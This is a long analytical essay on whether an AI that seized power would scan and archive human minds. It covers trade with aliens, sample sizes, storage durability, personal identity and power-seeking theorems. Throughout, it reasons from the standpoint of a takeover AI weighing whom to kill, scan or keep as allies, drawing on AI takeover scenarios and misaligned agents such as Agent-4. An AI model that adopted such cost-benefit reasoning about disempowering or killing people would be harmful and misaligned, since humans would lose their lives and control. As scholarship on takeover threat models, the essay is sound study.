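A sample could protect the AI's knowledge of its own past if a rival tampered with its memory or it lost its early files in a war. The engineers who built it, and a few thousand people who lived through the same years, would be independent witnesses. The AI would have to run them to question them, unless it could read their memories directly from the data.

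An archive is much worse insurance against the loss of the AI. Records can't start themselves, so if the AI were destroyed, somebody else would have to find the archive and know how to use it. The AI could build a machine that would start running people if the AI's signals stopped, but people living in a shelter wouldn't need one.

### Goals the AI has not settled

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 puts off most of the decision about its real goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that training has reinforced less explicit drives too, including curiosity and a wish to gain knowledge. An AI like this could settle its goals centuries after the takeover and find that human minds mattered to some of them.

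Keeping its options open is the use that best fits a policy of storing everyone, because an AI that doesn't know what it will want can't know which people it will want. It might turn out to care about humans in general, in which case a sample would be enough, or about every person it had killed. It would have no reason to run anyone until it had decided what it wanted.

But running a few people might help it decide. In the same story, training gradually changes what words mean in an earlier AI's idea of itself, so that a convenient turn of phrase, for instance, no longer counts as dishonest. An AI that wanted to recover what its trainers had meant by "honest" could study their writings, or run them and ask.

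### What buyers would pay for

The dispute over buyers matters most for trade, because it determines whether an archive is the right thing for the AI to hold. The commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* who thought uploads would suit the widest range of buyers also argued that they would bring a higher price. An AI that kept people alive on an undisturbed Earth could trade only with the rare altruists who want exactly that, while an AI with scans could also trade with curious zookeepers, who would bid against the altruists.

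Greenblatt replied that some buyers would object to uploading people against their wishes. He expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from agents who want to satisfy people's wishes properly. Such agents would naturally favor a rule against uploading people who would regard it as death, and the AI could follow that rule with little extra effort.

The commenter grants that many civilisations might converge on a rule of respecting other beings' boundaries. But they think the rule leaves much open, and that aliens could care about so many things that their wishes are unlikely to match what living humans want. An alien might want to give people "a pretty nice zoo" arranged partly for some other purpose. The commenter also suspects that most people would accept being uploaded if they thought about it for a month.

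Elsewhere in the thread, Greenblatt compares the buyers to humans and asks whether people who met aliens on the aliens' home planet, and could use its matter for computers, would do something to them that the aliens considered as bad as being killed. One reader imagines a planet whose inhabitants want to build a superintelligence that will turn them all into paperclips, including their children, and predicts that a significant number of humans would demand to stop them by force. Another thinks humans might upload the aliens regardless of what the aliens wanted, because the same matter could then support vastly more minds. These replies are only guesses about humans, but they show that an agent can care about others and still overrule them.

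The argument about price is incomplete because an AI that kept people alive could still scan them when a zookeeper ordered scans. At first it could sell to every buyer, whereas an AI that kept only scans would lose the altruists. Over hundreds of millions of years, though, the people on Earth would become remote descendants of the ones the AI had spared, and it could not supply the people of 2030 unless it had scanned them before they died. If meetings with aliens are that far off, the commenter is right that living people alone would not satisfy every buyer. Greenblatt's altruists would presumably accept scans of people who had agreed to be scanned.

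### The numbers people give

Greenblatt gives a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake, and a 75% chance that trade would give them enough reason, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody outbids the altruists. If both conditions were certain to hold and the two reasons were independent, the chance that at least one reason applied would be 84%. If each condition had only an even chance of holding, the trade figure would fall to 19% and the combined one to 47%. Greenblatt also says that the two reasons are correlated, and that he would lower both numbers if he learned that humans, on reflection, wouldn't care to rescue other humans. His original post had reached a similar estimate, about 70%, from an 85% chance of some small motive to spare people and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. He became somewhat less optimistic during the discussion.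 One reader said they never know how seriously to take such percentages, and wondered whether anyone knows enough to estimate the chances.

Turchin's 2%, by contrast, is an estimate of how much safer an AI would be if it preserved people. It rests on his guess, which he doesn't support with a calculation, that having preserved humans would matter in one in ten of the simulations or meetings with aliens. It also counts only the cases in which preserving people helps. If it helped in 60% of the cases where it made a difference and did harm in the other 40%, the net gain would be 0.4%. Turchin answers this kind of objection by saying that the two mistakes are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can kill them later, while one that kills them can't change its mind. This is a fair point about a young AI that is unsure of its position, but being able to kill people later doesn't help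 if the harm comes without warning.

### What one more record is worth

Economists have studied a similar question about wild species. In the 1990s, some conservationists hoped drug companies would pay to protect rainforests because any plant might contain a new medicine. In *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (1996), Simpson, Sedjo and Reid calculated the most a company should pay to save one more species.

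In their model, a company tests species one after another until it finds a chemical that treats some disease. Each test costs *c*, each species has a chance *p* of containing a suitable chemical, and success earns *R*. An extra species matters only if the other *n* all fail, which happens with a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n*, so it is worth (*pR* − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is high, the company will almost certainly succeed before it reaches the extra species, and if *p* is low, the extra species will almost certainly fail too. *Biodiversity Prospecting*, a plain-language account from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, says of the second case that useful species must be very rare if no two of them can stand in for each other, so any given species is unlikely to hold a cure.

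Simpson and colleagues chose the value of *p* that made the extra species worth the most. With 250,000 plant species, a cost of $3,600 per test and $450 million for a success, that value is 12 in a million. The extra species is then worth about $9,400, counting all the new drugs that companies could be expected to look for in future. If *p* is 40 in a million instead, the same formula gives less than $70.

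The same reasoning applies to human records when one person can stand in for another. In the earlier invented example, the full archive took 1 unit of resources and had a 1% chance of a use worth 5,000 units. Now suppose the use needs only one suitable person, and one person in 1,000 is suitable. The first record the AI stores is then worth 5,000 × 1% × 1/1,000, or 0.05 units.

| Records already stored | Chance that none of them is suitable | Expected worth of one more |
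|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 0.000002 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000002% | 0.0000000001 |

On average a record takes 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ units to make and keep, so the AI should stop at about 20,000 people. The sample could be smaller if the AI used what it had learned about people from the internet to pick individuals who differed in language, work and temperament.

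In drug prospecting, the most that an extra species could be worth was modest compared with the price of the land it needed, but a record of a mind in this example costs so little that even a modest value can exceed its cost. If only one person in eight billion is suitable, the last record is worth about 18 times its cost. The formula implies that the AI should store everybody if it expects fewer than about six people on Earth to be suitable, as long as there is at least a 2% chance that somebody is. If it expects more than about six, it can leave some people out.

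Those figures are calculated as if every record took the same effort, which is surely wrong. Finding the last few million people, in bunkers, on ships and in remote valleys, would take far longer than finding the first billion. The AI would therefore stop before it had recorded everyone in many cases where, by those figures, it should finish.

### Uses in which every person counts

Substitution fails when each person is worth something separately. Matolcsi's rewards work this way for part of their range. If the reward falls evenly from ten planets to two as the number of deaths rises, each death reduces it by a billionth of a planet. For Earth-sized planets, that is about six trillion tonnes of matter per person, while Turchin allows about ten tonnes to house someone in a space station. An AI that took such an offer seriously would go to great trouble to save even the last person, and it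 would have to keep them alive rather than just store a record of them.

A buyer who wanted families reunited would also value each person's record separately, as would an AI that came to regret each killing. For uses like these, a sample of 20,000 is worth one 400,000th as much as the full archive.

An AI that didn't know which kind of use would turn up could store 20,000 people with almost no resources, and would then have to decide whether to use nearly one more unit to store the rest. As before, storing the rest is worthwhile if there is at least a one in 4,000 chance of a use that needs everyone. Since the chance of any use at all is 1%, the AI should store everyone if at least one in forty of the possible uses requires everyone. This is a modest requirement, but it depends on the archive taking as few resources as assumed. If scanning everyone took 40 units instead of 1, every possible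 use would have to require everyone.

### Choosing whom to save

A young AI might not have time to scan everyone. Martin Weitzman considered a version of this problem in *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), in which Noah doesn't have room for every species and must decide which to take aboard. Weitzman pictured each species as a library, whose distinctiveness is the number of its books that no other library holds. He ranked species by the formula (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* / *C*, where *D* is distinctiveness, *U* is how much people value the species for itself, Δ*P* is how much protection raises its chance of surviving, and *C* is what the protection costs.

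The ranking would work in much the same way for people. For someone in a large city, with *D* and *U* both set at 1, a scan takes one robot-hour and raises the chance that a usable record exists from 0 to 0.9, so the score is 1.8. The last fluent speaker of a language might have a *D* of 30, but if she lives a day's journey away and scanning her takes 25 robot-hours, her score is only about 1.1. If the robots are already in her village and need just two hours, it is about 14. Someone whose brain Nectome has already preserved might have an 80% chance of surviving as a record without a scan, so another robot-hour would add little, and the score would be 0.2.

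The scores also change as the ark fills. Once the AI has stored the last speaker's sister, who spoke the language with her every day, fewer books remain that only the last speaker holds.

Weitzman found that the best policy is nearly always to protect some species as fully as possible and others not at all, with at most one in between. If that carries over to people, an AI short of time should make complete records of the people at the top of its list and none of the rest, rather than a rough scan of everybody.

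If a buyer pays the same for each person, distinctiveness no longer affects the ranking, which depends only on how quickly the robots can reach people and how likely the scan is to work. The AI would begin with the big cities and might never get to the submarine crews.

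## Does a record lose anything by staying unrun?

An AI that stores people and waits assumes that their records will be as good later as on the day it made them. That assumption could fail in three ways. The data could decay, or the AI could lose the means to read them. The AI's reasons for wanting the data could disappear, even if the data stayed perfect. Or the wait could harm the stored people, who have no life while nobody runs them. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to count that harm.

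### Keeping the data intact

A stored bit is like the pebble in a groove described earlier. The heat around it keeps shaking it and will sooner or later knock it across. The average wait depends on how high the ridge between the two sides is, and de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, give the usual formula for it:

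τ = e^(Δ*E*/*kT*) / *f*₀

Here τ is the average wait, Δ*E* is the energy needed to get over the ridge, *kT* is the typical energy of thermal shaking at temperature *T*, and *f*₀ is the number of pushes a second, which de Vries and colleagues put at about a billion. To keep all but one bit in 100,000 correct for a million years, Δ*E* must be at least 63 times *kT*. For a billion years it must be 70 times *kT*. A ridge only 11% higher therefore lasts a thousand times as long, and de Vries and colleagues say present technology can easily build one. Halving the absolute temperature multiplies the wait for a 63 *kT* bit by about 10^27, after which other causes of damage, such as cosmic rays, would matter far more than heat.

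They also tested fine tungsten lines sealed inside silicon nitride. After an hour at 200°C, which by their formula is equivalent to more than a million years at room temperature, they saw no damage under an electron microscope. This is encouraging, but it is an extrapolation from one hour, and the formula assumes that one jolt of thermal energy is enough to flip a bit. They note that ageing tests can't reveal other causes of loss, such as theft, a meteor or the Sun swelling into a red giant.

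Microsoft has developed a system closer to practical use. In *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, Allison, Anderson and colleagues wrote 4.8 terabytes into a square of glass 12 centimetres across and 2 millimetres thick. Their ageing tests on a cheaper glass suggest that the data would last more than 10,000 years. One person's petabyte would take about 208 of these squares, or 13 kilograms of glass. If the glass lasted 10,000 years and the AI had to wait 200 million years to meet a buyer, it would have to rewrite the archive 20,000 times.

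Some bits will flip in any material, so engineers store extra bits, calculated from the data, that can be used to work out which bits are wrong. The simplest of these error-correcting codes stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If 1% of the stored bits are wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, because at least two of the three copies have to be wrong. Better codes need far less space. In *High-fidelity six-dimensional optical data storage*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built an experimental disc on which 0.55% of the bits were read incorrectly. They project that correcting those errors would take only about 5% of the disc's capacity.

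A coded record reads back perfectly until the share of wrong bits exceeds what the code can correct. It then fails quite suddenly rather than fading gradually. To prevent this, the AI must read the record, correct it and write a fresh copy before the errors reach that limit, but it doesn't have to run the person. If one bit in 10,000 flips each year and the code can correct one in 100, the AI has about a century to make each new copy.

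### Copies, and what destroys them all

An AI would also keep several copies, so that it could replace one that failed outright. Suppose it keeps three, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and replaces any missing copy at the end of the year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over a million years, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Without the yearly replacement, the last of the three copies would survive for only about 180 years on average.

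With ten copies, the yearly chance of losing a record falls to 10⁻²⁰, and the AI would almost certainly lose nothing over two billion years. Ten copies of everyone's record, stored in DNA, would weigh only 370 tonnes.

But the calculation works only if nothing can destroy all the copies at once. The last column of the table adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that would destroy them all.

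| Copies | Chance of losing all in a year | Chance over a million years | The same, with a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 63% |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 63% |

Once the calculation includes disasters that would destroy every copy at once, keeping ten copies instead of five doesn't improve the archive's chance of survival. For a 90% chance of still holding the archive after 200 million years, the AI would need to keep the combined yearly chance of all such disasters below about one in two billion.

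Experience with ordinary computers suggests that failures often share a cause. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, cites a log of faults among 368 disks at Berkeley, in which a single power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. It also describes a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of September 2001. The centre's backup across the river took over as planned, but staff couldn't reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually failed too.

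"A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-Term Digital Storage" models linked faults with a factor α, which shortens the expected time to the next fault once one has happened. Each extra copy multiplies the expected life of the data by about four million if faults are independent and disks take 20 minutes to replace. At the worst value of α in the paper, each extra copy multiplies it by ten.

Baker and colleagues find that silent faults are just as dangerous as visible ones. A disk crash is obvious, but nobody notices a few spoiled bits until somebody reads them. They calculate that two copies on mid-2000s disks would have a 79% chance of losing data within 50 years if nobody looked for silent faults. Checking three times a year cuts that to 0.8%, or to 7.8% if one fault makes the next ten times as likely. A record that an AI stored and never opened would be at the greatest risk of this kind.

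The AI itself would create some of the shared causes. A fault in the software that checks and rewrites every copy could spoil all of them. If the AI encrypted the archive against thieves and lost the key, every copy would become useless at once. The AI could reduce other shared risks by spreading the copies among the stars, but then repairs would be slow. If the nearest spare copy is ten light-years away, replacing a lost one takes at least 20 years, counting the request and the reply. Ten copies with the same 1% yearly risk would then have a 0.2% chance of all failing within a million years, which is still low but far above 10⁻¹⁴.

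### Being able to read it

De Vries and colleagues found a different kind of loss when they stored data as QR codes and heated them. The top layer of the material cracked and changed the colours that the camera saw, so the software could no longer read many of the codes, although the tungsten that held the data was still in place.

Baker and colleagues list several ways that stored data becomes unusable over decades. Machines that read old media disappear, companies stop supporting their file formats, and people forget what the files were. In one of their cases, a large technology company closed a research laboratory and sent copies of its projects on tape to another laboratory. By the time researchers wanted the data, nobody could tell which tape held what, and there was too much to index again. An AI that kept good notes would be less careless, but a petabyte of synapse strengths would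 still be meaningless without a description of what each number stands for.

Running a brain record also takes much more than decoding it. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) explain that images of a brain don't yet give the quantities a simulation needs, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how easily each neuron fires. Two synapses that look alike can behave differently. They propose training a program to predict behaviour from structure, including the molecules present. The training data, which don't yet exist, would have to come from tissue that researchers had both imaged in detail and tested while alive, probably covering hundreds of kinds of synapse under several conditions.

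Working out this translation requires living neurons, which an AI might no longer have after a takeover if it scanned all eight billion people and killed them before doing the research. It could try to grow human nerve tissue from stored cells or genomes, but that would show how human neurons behave in general, not how a particular person's neurons had behaved. So the AI would do better to finish the research while it still had living brains, or to keep frozen cells with the archive. It would also have to keep a model of the human body, because an emulated brain needs something to feel, move and breathe with. Every record depends on the translator and the body model, so the whole archive would be useless without them. Both are much smaller than the records, so the AI could copy them thousands of times.

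The AI might also misread a record without knowing it. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examines models of fruit-fly brain circuits whose makers know the wiring but have to adjust the other settings until the model works. In a model of the region where flies learn about smells, the real wiring was more accurate than a shuffled version by 0.09 when each had its own best settings. When Liu allowed only settings that agreed with independent measurements, the real wiring was less accurate by the same margin. At the value that imaging implied for one crucial setting, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all. An AI that had only a person's wiring, and adjusted the other settings until a sensible person seemed to wake up, might have built a working mind without recovering the original person.

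The best protection is to keep more detail than seems necessary. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival, reports strong disagreement over how much detail a scan must capture to preserve someone's identity. Because nobody can settle the question yet, most people in the field favour preserving as much of the brain's molecular structure as possible.

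A stored record gains no information over time, but its owner can also become much better at extracting what is there. Baker and colleagues recall that the Soviet probes Venera 9 and 10 sent back photographs of Venus in 1975 that scientists dismissed as very poor. About 28 years later, an American scientist used new software to bring out much more detail.

A record loses no information by staying unrun if the AI keeps checking its copies, guards against anything that could destroy them all, and keeps the means of reading them. Running people would protect their records only indirectly, by showing whether the scans had worked. Maintaining the records looks easy for a few thousand years, but over hundreds of millions of years the biggest threat to the archive is probably something that happens to the AI itself, such as a war or a change in its goals.

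### Uses that expire

A perfect record can still become less useful, because some uses exist only in the first years after a takeover, while there are human survivors to manage or allies to keep. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. If an ally had helped in return for a promise that his parents would live on as emulations, he would presumably want to talk to them, so storing them wouldn't be enough. Once the AI no longer needed him, it would no longer need to run his parents.

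An AI has more reason to run a record now if the record's use will expire. In the earlier invented example, running everyone took 1,000 units of resources, so running 8,000 people takes 0.001 units. Suppose these 8,000 come from the same towns as the survivors, and running them would let the AI foresee and prevent a revolt. There is a 20% chance of a revolt, which would lose the AI 0.05 units.

If the AI runs the 8,000 now, it gains 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.001, or 0.009 units on average. If it waits for signs of trouble, it loses the 0.001 only if signs appear. But if they appear early enough in only half the cases, waiting gains 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.001), or 0.0049, so the AI should run the people now. If the signs always came in time, waiting would gain 0.0098 and be slightly better. If they come in time in half the cases, the AI should run the people now when the chance of a revolt is above about 4%,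 and otherwise wait.

Waiting can do harm here because the chance to use the records may pass before the AI learns whether it needs them. Dixit and Pindyck's firm can also lose an opportunity by waiting, but the AI has an easier choice because it can run copies of 8,000 people and still have all eight billion records for later. An early use is therefore a reason to run only the people it requires.

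Only a large early offer would justify running everybody. A rival AI with some fondness for humans might offer peace in return for seeing them all live. If the reward were certain and immediate, it would have to exceed 990 units, as before. If the offer lapsed while the AI storing the records waited for a better one, that AI would lose it for good.

The records would also lose value gradually as the AI learned more about people in general, because it could more easily use invented people in place of stored ones. Suppose that three quarters of the archive's expected value of 40 units came from uses that any human could serve, and that after a century the AI no longer needed real people for them. The archive would still be worth 10 units. The delay and the scanning would be over by then, so the AI would weigh those 10 units against the upkeep alone. It would delete the archive only if almost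 every use had gone, or if the records had become dangerous to own.

A record could become more valuable for other uses as the alternatives disappeared. Baker and colleagues mention eclipses that Chinese astronomers recorded on bones and tortoise shells in the twelfth century BC. About 3,200 years later, researchers used those records to work out how much the Earth's rotation had slowed, and from that estimated the stiffness of the rock beneath its crust. The bones were useful because hardly anyone else had recorded an eclipse that early. A record of an ordinary person from 2030 might likewise become more interesting once nobody else had one, at least to a buyer who wanted to know about 2030.

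A record probably loses some value to the AI by staying unrun, but the AI can avoid much of that loss by running a few people early. The loss is large only if most of the AI's possible uses for human minds must come soon after the takeover, which no one has shown.

### Whether a stored person is dead

A stored person wouldn't experience the wait, however long it lasted. If robots scanned someone on a Tuesday and the AI first ran the record 200 million years later, that person would remember Tuesday and then whatever came next. They would have lost everyone they knew, unless the AI ran those people's records too, but they wouldn't have been lonely or bored in the meantime.

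A stored person who is never run has no further experiences, and Greenblatt counts such people as dead. He treats humanity as extinct only if everyone is dead within 300 years of the takeover, but after 300 years nobody could tell whether a stored person was dead in his sense without knowing whether the AI would run them later.

Thomas Nagel considered similar cases in his essay *Death* (1970). He argued that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things that more life would have brought, even if it isn't unpleasant and the dead don't notice it. He observed that most people would have little preference between dying at once and falling into a coma that ended in death 20 years later. But he thought it would be wrong to pity people who were frozen for a time and lost none of their conscious life as a result.

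On this view, a paused person who eventually resumes has lost little or nothing, while one who never resumes has lost as much as someone who died on the day of the scan. A stored person's expected loss lies somewhere in between. Suppose a 40-year-old would otherwise have lived another 40 years, and there is a 1% chance that the AI will ever run her. Storage then makes up for her loss on average only if she would live at least 4,000 years once run, with a life as good as the one she had.

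In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. He argued that what matters in survival is the chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to someone later, whatever causes the link. By that standard, being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. For a few minutes in Parfit's story, the traveller exists only as a radio signal. A mind stored in an archive would be in a similar state for much longer.

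In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers imagined replacing a brain with working electronic parts, 1% at a time, and asked when the person could have ceased to exist. He thought it more plausible that the person would survive, and said he would happily upload himself if he could do it gradually. An AI that took over would give people no such choice. It would destroy each brain and might wait a very long time before running anything, so people who accept Chalmers's gradual case could still doubt that they would survive in an archive.

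Permanent storage is no better than death, both on Nagel's view and on the view that people are patterns rather than particular lumps of matter. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* defends the pattern view by pointing out that the molecules in a living body are always changing while the person remains. Because a stored pattern still exists, this view might seem to imply that the stored person is alive all along, but the Foundation hopes that people will return to life, or at least that others will be able to retrieve their memories. Parfit's standard also requires a later person to whom the earlier one can be linked, and there is no such person if no emulation ever runs.

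If Parfit is right, running the record could still give a stored person back most of what she lost, and she risks losing that chance every year that the AI might delete it. If a person can't outlast her own brain, she died when the robots scanned her, and a later emulation would be somebody new with her memories. In that case she loses nothing more by staying unrun. The same is true if emulations aren't conscious, because running one wouldn't give anybody a life.

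### Who else might run them

Being run is not always better than staying stored. One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that most people would prefer living in a barely adequate shelter to being stored. Greenblatt's count of deaths includes people uploaded without consent who would strongly dislike what happened to them afterwards. He also mentions that an AI might threaten to harm people to extract something from agents who care about them, which could lead to outcomes worse than death.

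A stored person can't suffer while nobody runs them, but they also can't refuse, escape or ask to be deleted. Anyone who gets hold of a record can run it any number of times, for any purpose. The risk of theft grows with time and with the number of copies, even though extra copies protect the person against deletion. If each copy has a one in 100 million chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft over a million years is about 3% with three copies and nearly 10% with ten.

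Nectome lets clients specify which world events would make it too dangerous to go on being preserved. If one of those events happens, Nectome says it will cremate them so that no malicious AI or person can get hold of their remains. The precaution is necessary because a chemically fixed brain can last without electricity in a place as cold as Arctic permafrost. That durability makes the method attractive, but it also means a brain could outlast Nectome and be found by anyone.

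The offer probably wouldn't work in a takeover. Nectome's staff would have to recognise the danger and act before the AI stopped them, and a surprise attack like the one in *AI 2027* might leave them only hours. They might also cremate clients after a false alarm, which couldn't be undone. Still, the arrangement gives clients a kind of option value that the AI's archive doesn't, because they can decide for themselves which futures they would rather not wake up in. An AI would make that decision for the people it scanned.

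Leaving people unrun barely harms the AI's own interests, provided that it maintains the archive and runs a few people early when there is good reason to. The wait itself does not harm the stored people if somebody eventually gives them a life they would accept. If nobody does, the wait amounts to death, and if the wrong owner runs them, they may be worse off than if the AI had kept no record of them.

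## Would a powerful AI bother to keep its options open?

Archiving human minds might take an AI little effort by its own standards, but it would still have to decide that it was worth doing. People who expect powerful AIs to keep their options open often rely on a mathematical result about agents in general. Philosophers have recently criticised both the result and what people infer from it.

### What the theorem counts

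*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward. The agent always acts to collect the most reward it can over time. The paper examines how many of the possible ways of assigning rewards would make a given action the best one.

Suppose an AI has the only scan of a woman's brain and must either delete it or keep it. Deleting it leads to one outcome, but keeping it allows three, because the AI can then leave the scan unrun forever, run it briefly as a test, or run it indefinitely. The AI values each of the four outcomes differently, but an observer doesn't know how it ranks them. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one the AI values most, there is a three in four chance that keeping the scan is best.

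Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, so that the second set would fit inside the first if its states were relabelled. If the agent has no other route to either set, then whatever the rewards are, at least as many ways of shuffling them favour the first action as the second. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving leaves thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score. Turner and colleagues also suggest that an agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would leave fewer options. Deleting a scan would similarly reduce an AI's options.

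This argument differs from the economists'. Dixit and Pindyck's firm waits because it will learn something, whereas the agent in the theorem knows its rewards from the start, and only the observer trying to predict it is uncertain. An AI could be uncertain about its own rewards if, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, it had not settled its goals. If it thought that each of the four outcomes might be worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, then on average deletion would be worth 1/2 and the best of the other three outcomes would be worth 3/4.

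But the theorem doesn't support leaving the records unrun. In the example, each outcome gets the 9 in 6 of the 24 cases, so leaving the scan unrun forever is best only one time in four, as often as deleting it. Turner and colleagues proved something similar about agents that care about their average reward in the long run. If such an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most ways of shuffling the rewards would lead the agent to settle in a different one. An archive that nobody ever runs is one such state.

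### What a small cost does

In the theorem, a goal that barely favours keeping the scan counts as much as one that strongly favours it. This matters if keeping the scan takes any resources. Suppose again that each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the AI, and that keeping the scan takes resources worth *c*. The chance that keeping it is best is then 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4.

| Resources needed to keep the scan | Chance that keeping it is best |
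|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 0% |

Whether a loss is small therefore depends on how much the AI cares about what happens to people. Suppose an AI values the best outcome for all eight billion records a thousandth of a galaxy more than the worst. A month's delay would lose it about a thirty-sixth of a galaxy, 28 times that difference. Three quarters of such AIs would prefer to have the archive if they lost nothing by making it, but none would accept a month's delay to make it.

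Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make precise what is right about the idea that agents seek power. He considers an agent with randomly drawn goals and every set of outcome probabilities it could bring about from a given position. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it also widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small enough risk to get it.

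An archive can meet only the weaker condition, since an AI that wanted no trace of humans to exist would gain nothing from being able to keep one. Even the weaker condition holds only if making and storing the archive takes no time or resources. An AI that scans everyone and later deletes the scans has lost a month, so it can't reach the position it would have been in if it had destroyed everyone at once. Tarsney accepts that this problem is general: most choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so this method can rarely rank real options. He thinks the tendency to seek power predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An AI that had already taken over would have that power, and an archive would add almost nothing to it.

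### Random goals and trained goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. If she faces a single choice between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. This differs from the three-in-four result because Gallow assumes that no later decisions depend on the choice.

Having later decisions to make does create a bias towards keeping options open. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because she should take the first prize only if she prefers it to every later one, which happens one time in ten if there are ten prizes. An AI that could decide each century whether to run, sell or delete its archive would be in a similar position, which is a reason to expect it to keep the archive at first.

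Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Deleting every record has a fairly predictable result, while keeping the records could lead to a sale, a theft or a change of mind. The two biases could therefore favour opposite choices, and Gallow doesn't offer a general way to tell which is stronger. He also points out that an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. If someone asks him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either.

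A bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards safety either. Suppose Sia can stop and live, or play Russian roulette and be offered the same choice again if she survives. Gallow shows that she may well be more likely to play than to stop, because playing can lead to more choices. By the same reasoning, an AI might risk its archive on a gamble.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting options at all. He adds a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, to Turner and colleagues' example. The agent can move around Dreamland, counting sheep, but can never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents would enter. One could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same. Thorstad thinks this reply also undermines the claim that agents avoid shutdown because it is only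 one state among many.

The number of options that an archive of human minds gives an AI matters only if the AI cares about the differences between them. An AI could run any combination of eight billion records, so the number of possible outcomes has more than two billion digits. If that number were enough to predict the AI's choice, the AI would be practically certain to keep the archive. But an AI could also open any combination of eight billion files of random numbers, and there is no reason to expect it to value those.

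Thorstad also objects that training doesn't shuffle an agent's values at random. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think it is mere luck that these values aren't reversed. Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They say designers usually try to specify good rewards, and some ways of shuffling rewards may be more likely than others in practice, but they think it may still be hard to avoid rewards that encourage bad behaviour.

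Training could make an AI more likely to keep people than a random agent would be. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects that most AIs would choose a world with humans over an otherwise identical world without them, because humans are so central to the data AIs learn from. The commenter adds that we can't infer from this whether an AI would give up a solar system's worth of computers for humans.

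The most general objection is that wanting something doesn't mean being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it. He is arguing against the claim that AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that states seek power without obliterating every competitor. The objection has less force against the prediction that an AI would store people, because a much weaker wish would be enough for that. But whether an AI would store them still depends on how strong the wish is compared with the effort, which the theorem doesn't measure.

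### From a slight preference to an act

Even an AI with a strong enough preference might never act on it. Greenblatt says people and organisations neglect tiny priorities partly because of transaction costs, the effort of arranging something rather than doing it. A university might gladly pay $50 to store a retired professor's notebooks, but they will be thrown away if it takes $2,000 of people's time to learn that they exist, find a room, ask the family and consult a lawyer.

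An AI could probably avoid much of this effort by giving the job to an extra copy of itself, which would know everything the original knew and wouldn't need persuading. That is a reason to agree with Greenblatt that AIs would handle small priorities better than people do, but it relies on a guess about how such an AI would be organised.

Unlike most small priorities, storing people also can't safely be put off. Fixing everyone's brain in a month might take 11 million robots, at a time when the AI also wanted every robot for building more robots. It could sensibly leave nearly any other minor task until it had more resources. But if it put this one off and the takeover or the construction killed everyone in the meantime, there would be nothing left to scan.

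A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggests another way a real preference could have no effect. The AI might care slightly about people and equally slightly about a nearly endless number of other things. If it had 1,000 such wishes and each delayed its expansion by a month, the total delay would be 83 years, and it would lose about 28 of the four billion galaxies within reach, or seven billionths of the total. With a million such wishes, it would lose seven millionths. An AI willing to set aside a billionth of its resources for each wish could easily fulfill them all. If it set aside only a billionth for all its minor wishes together, it would have to choose among them, and people might not be near the top.

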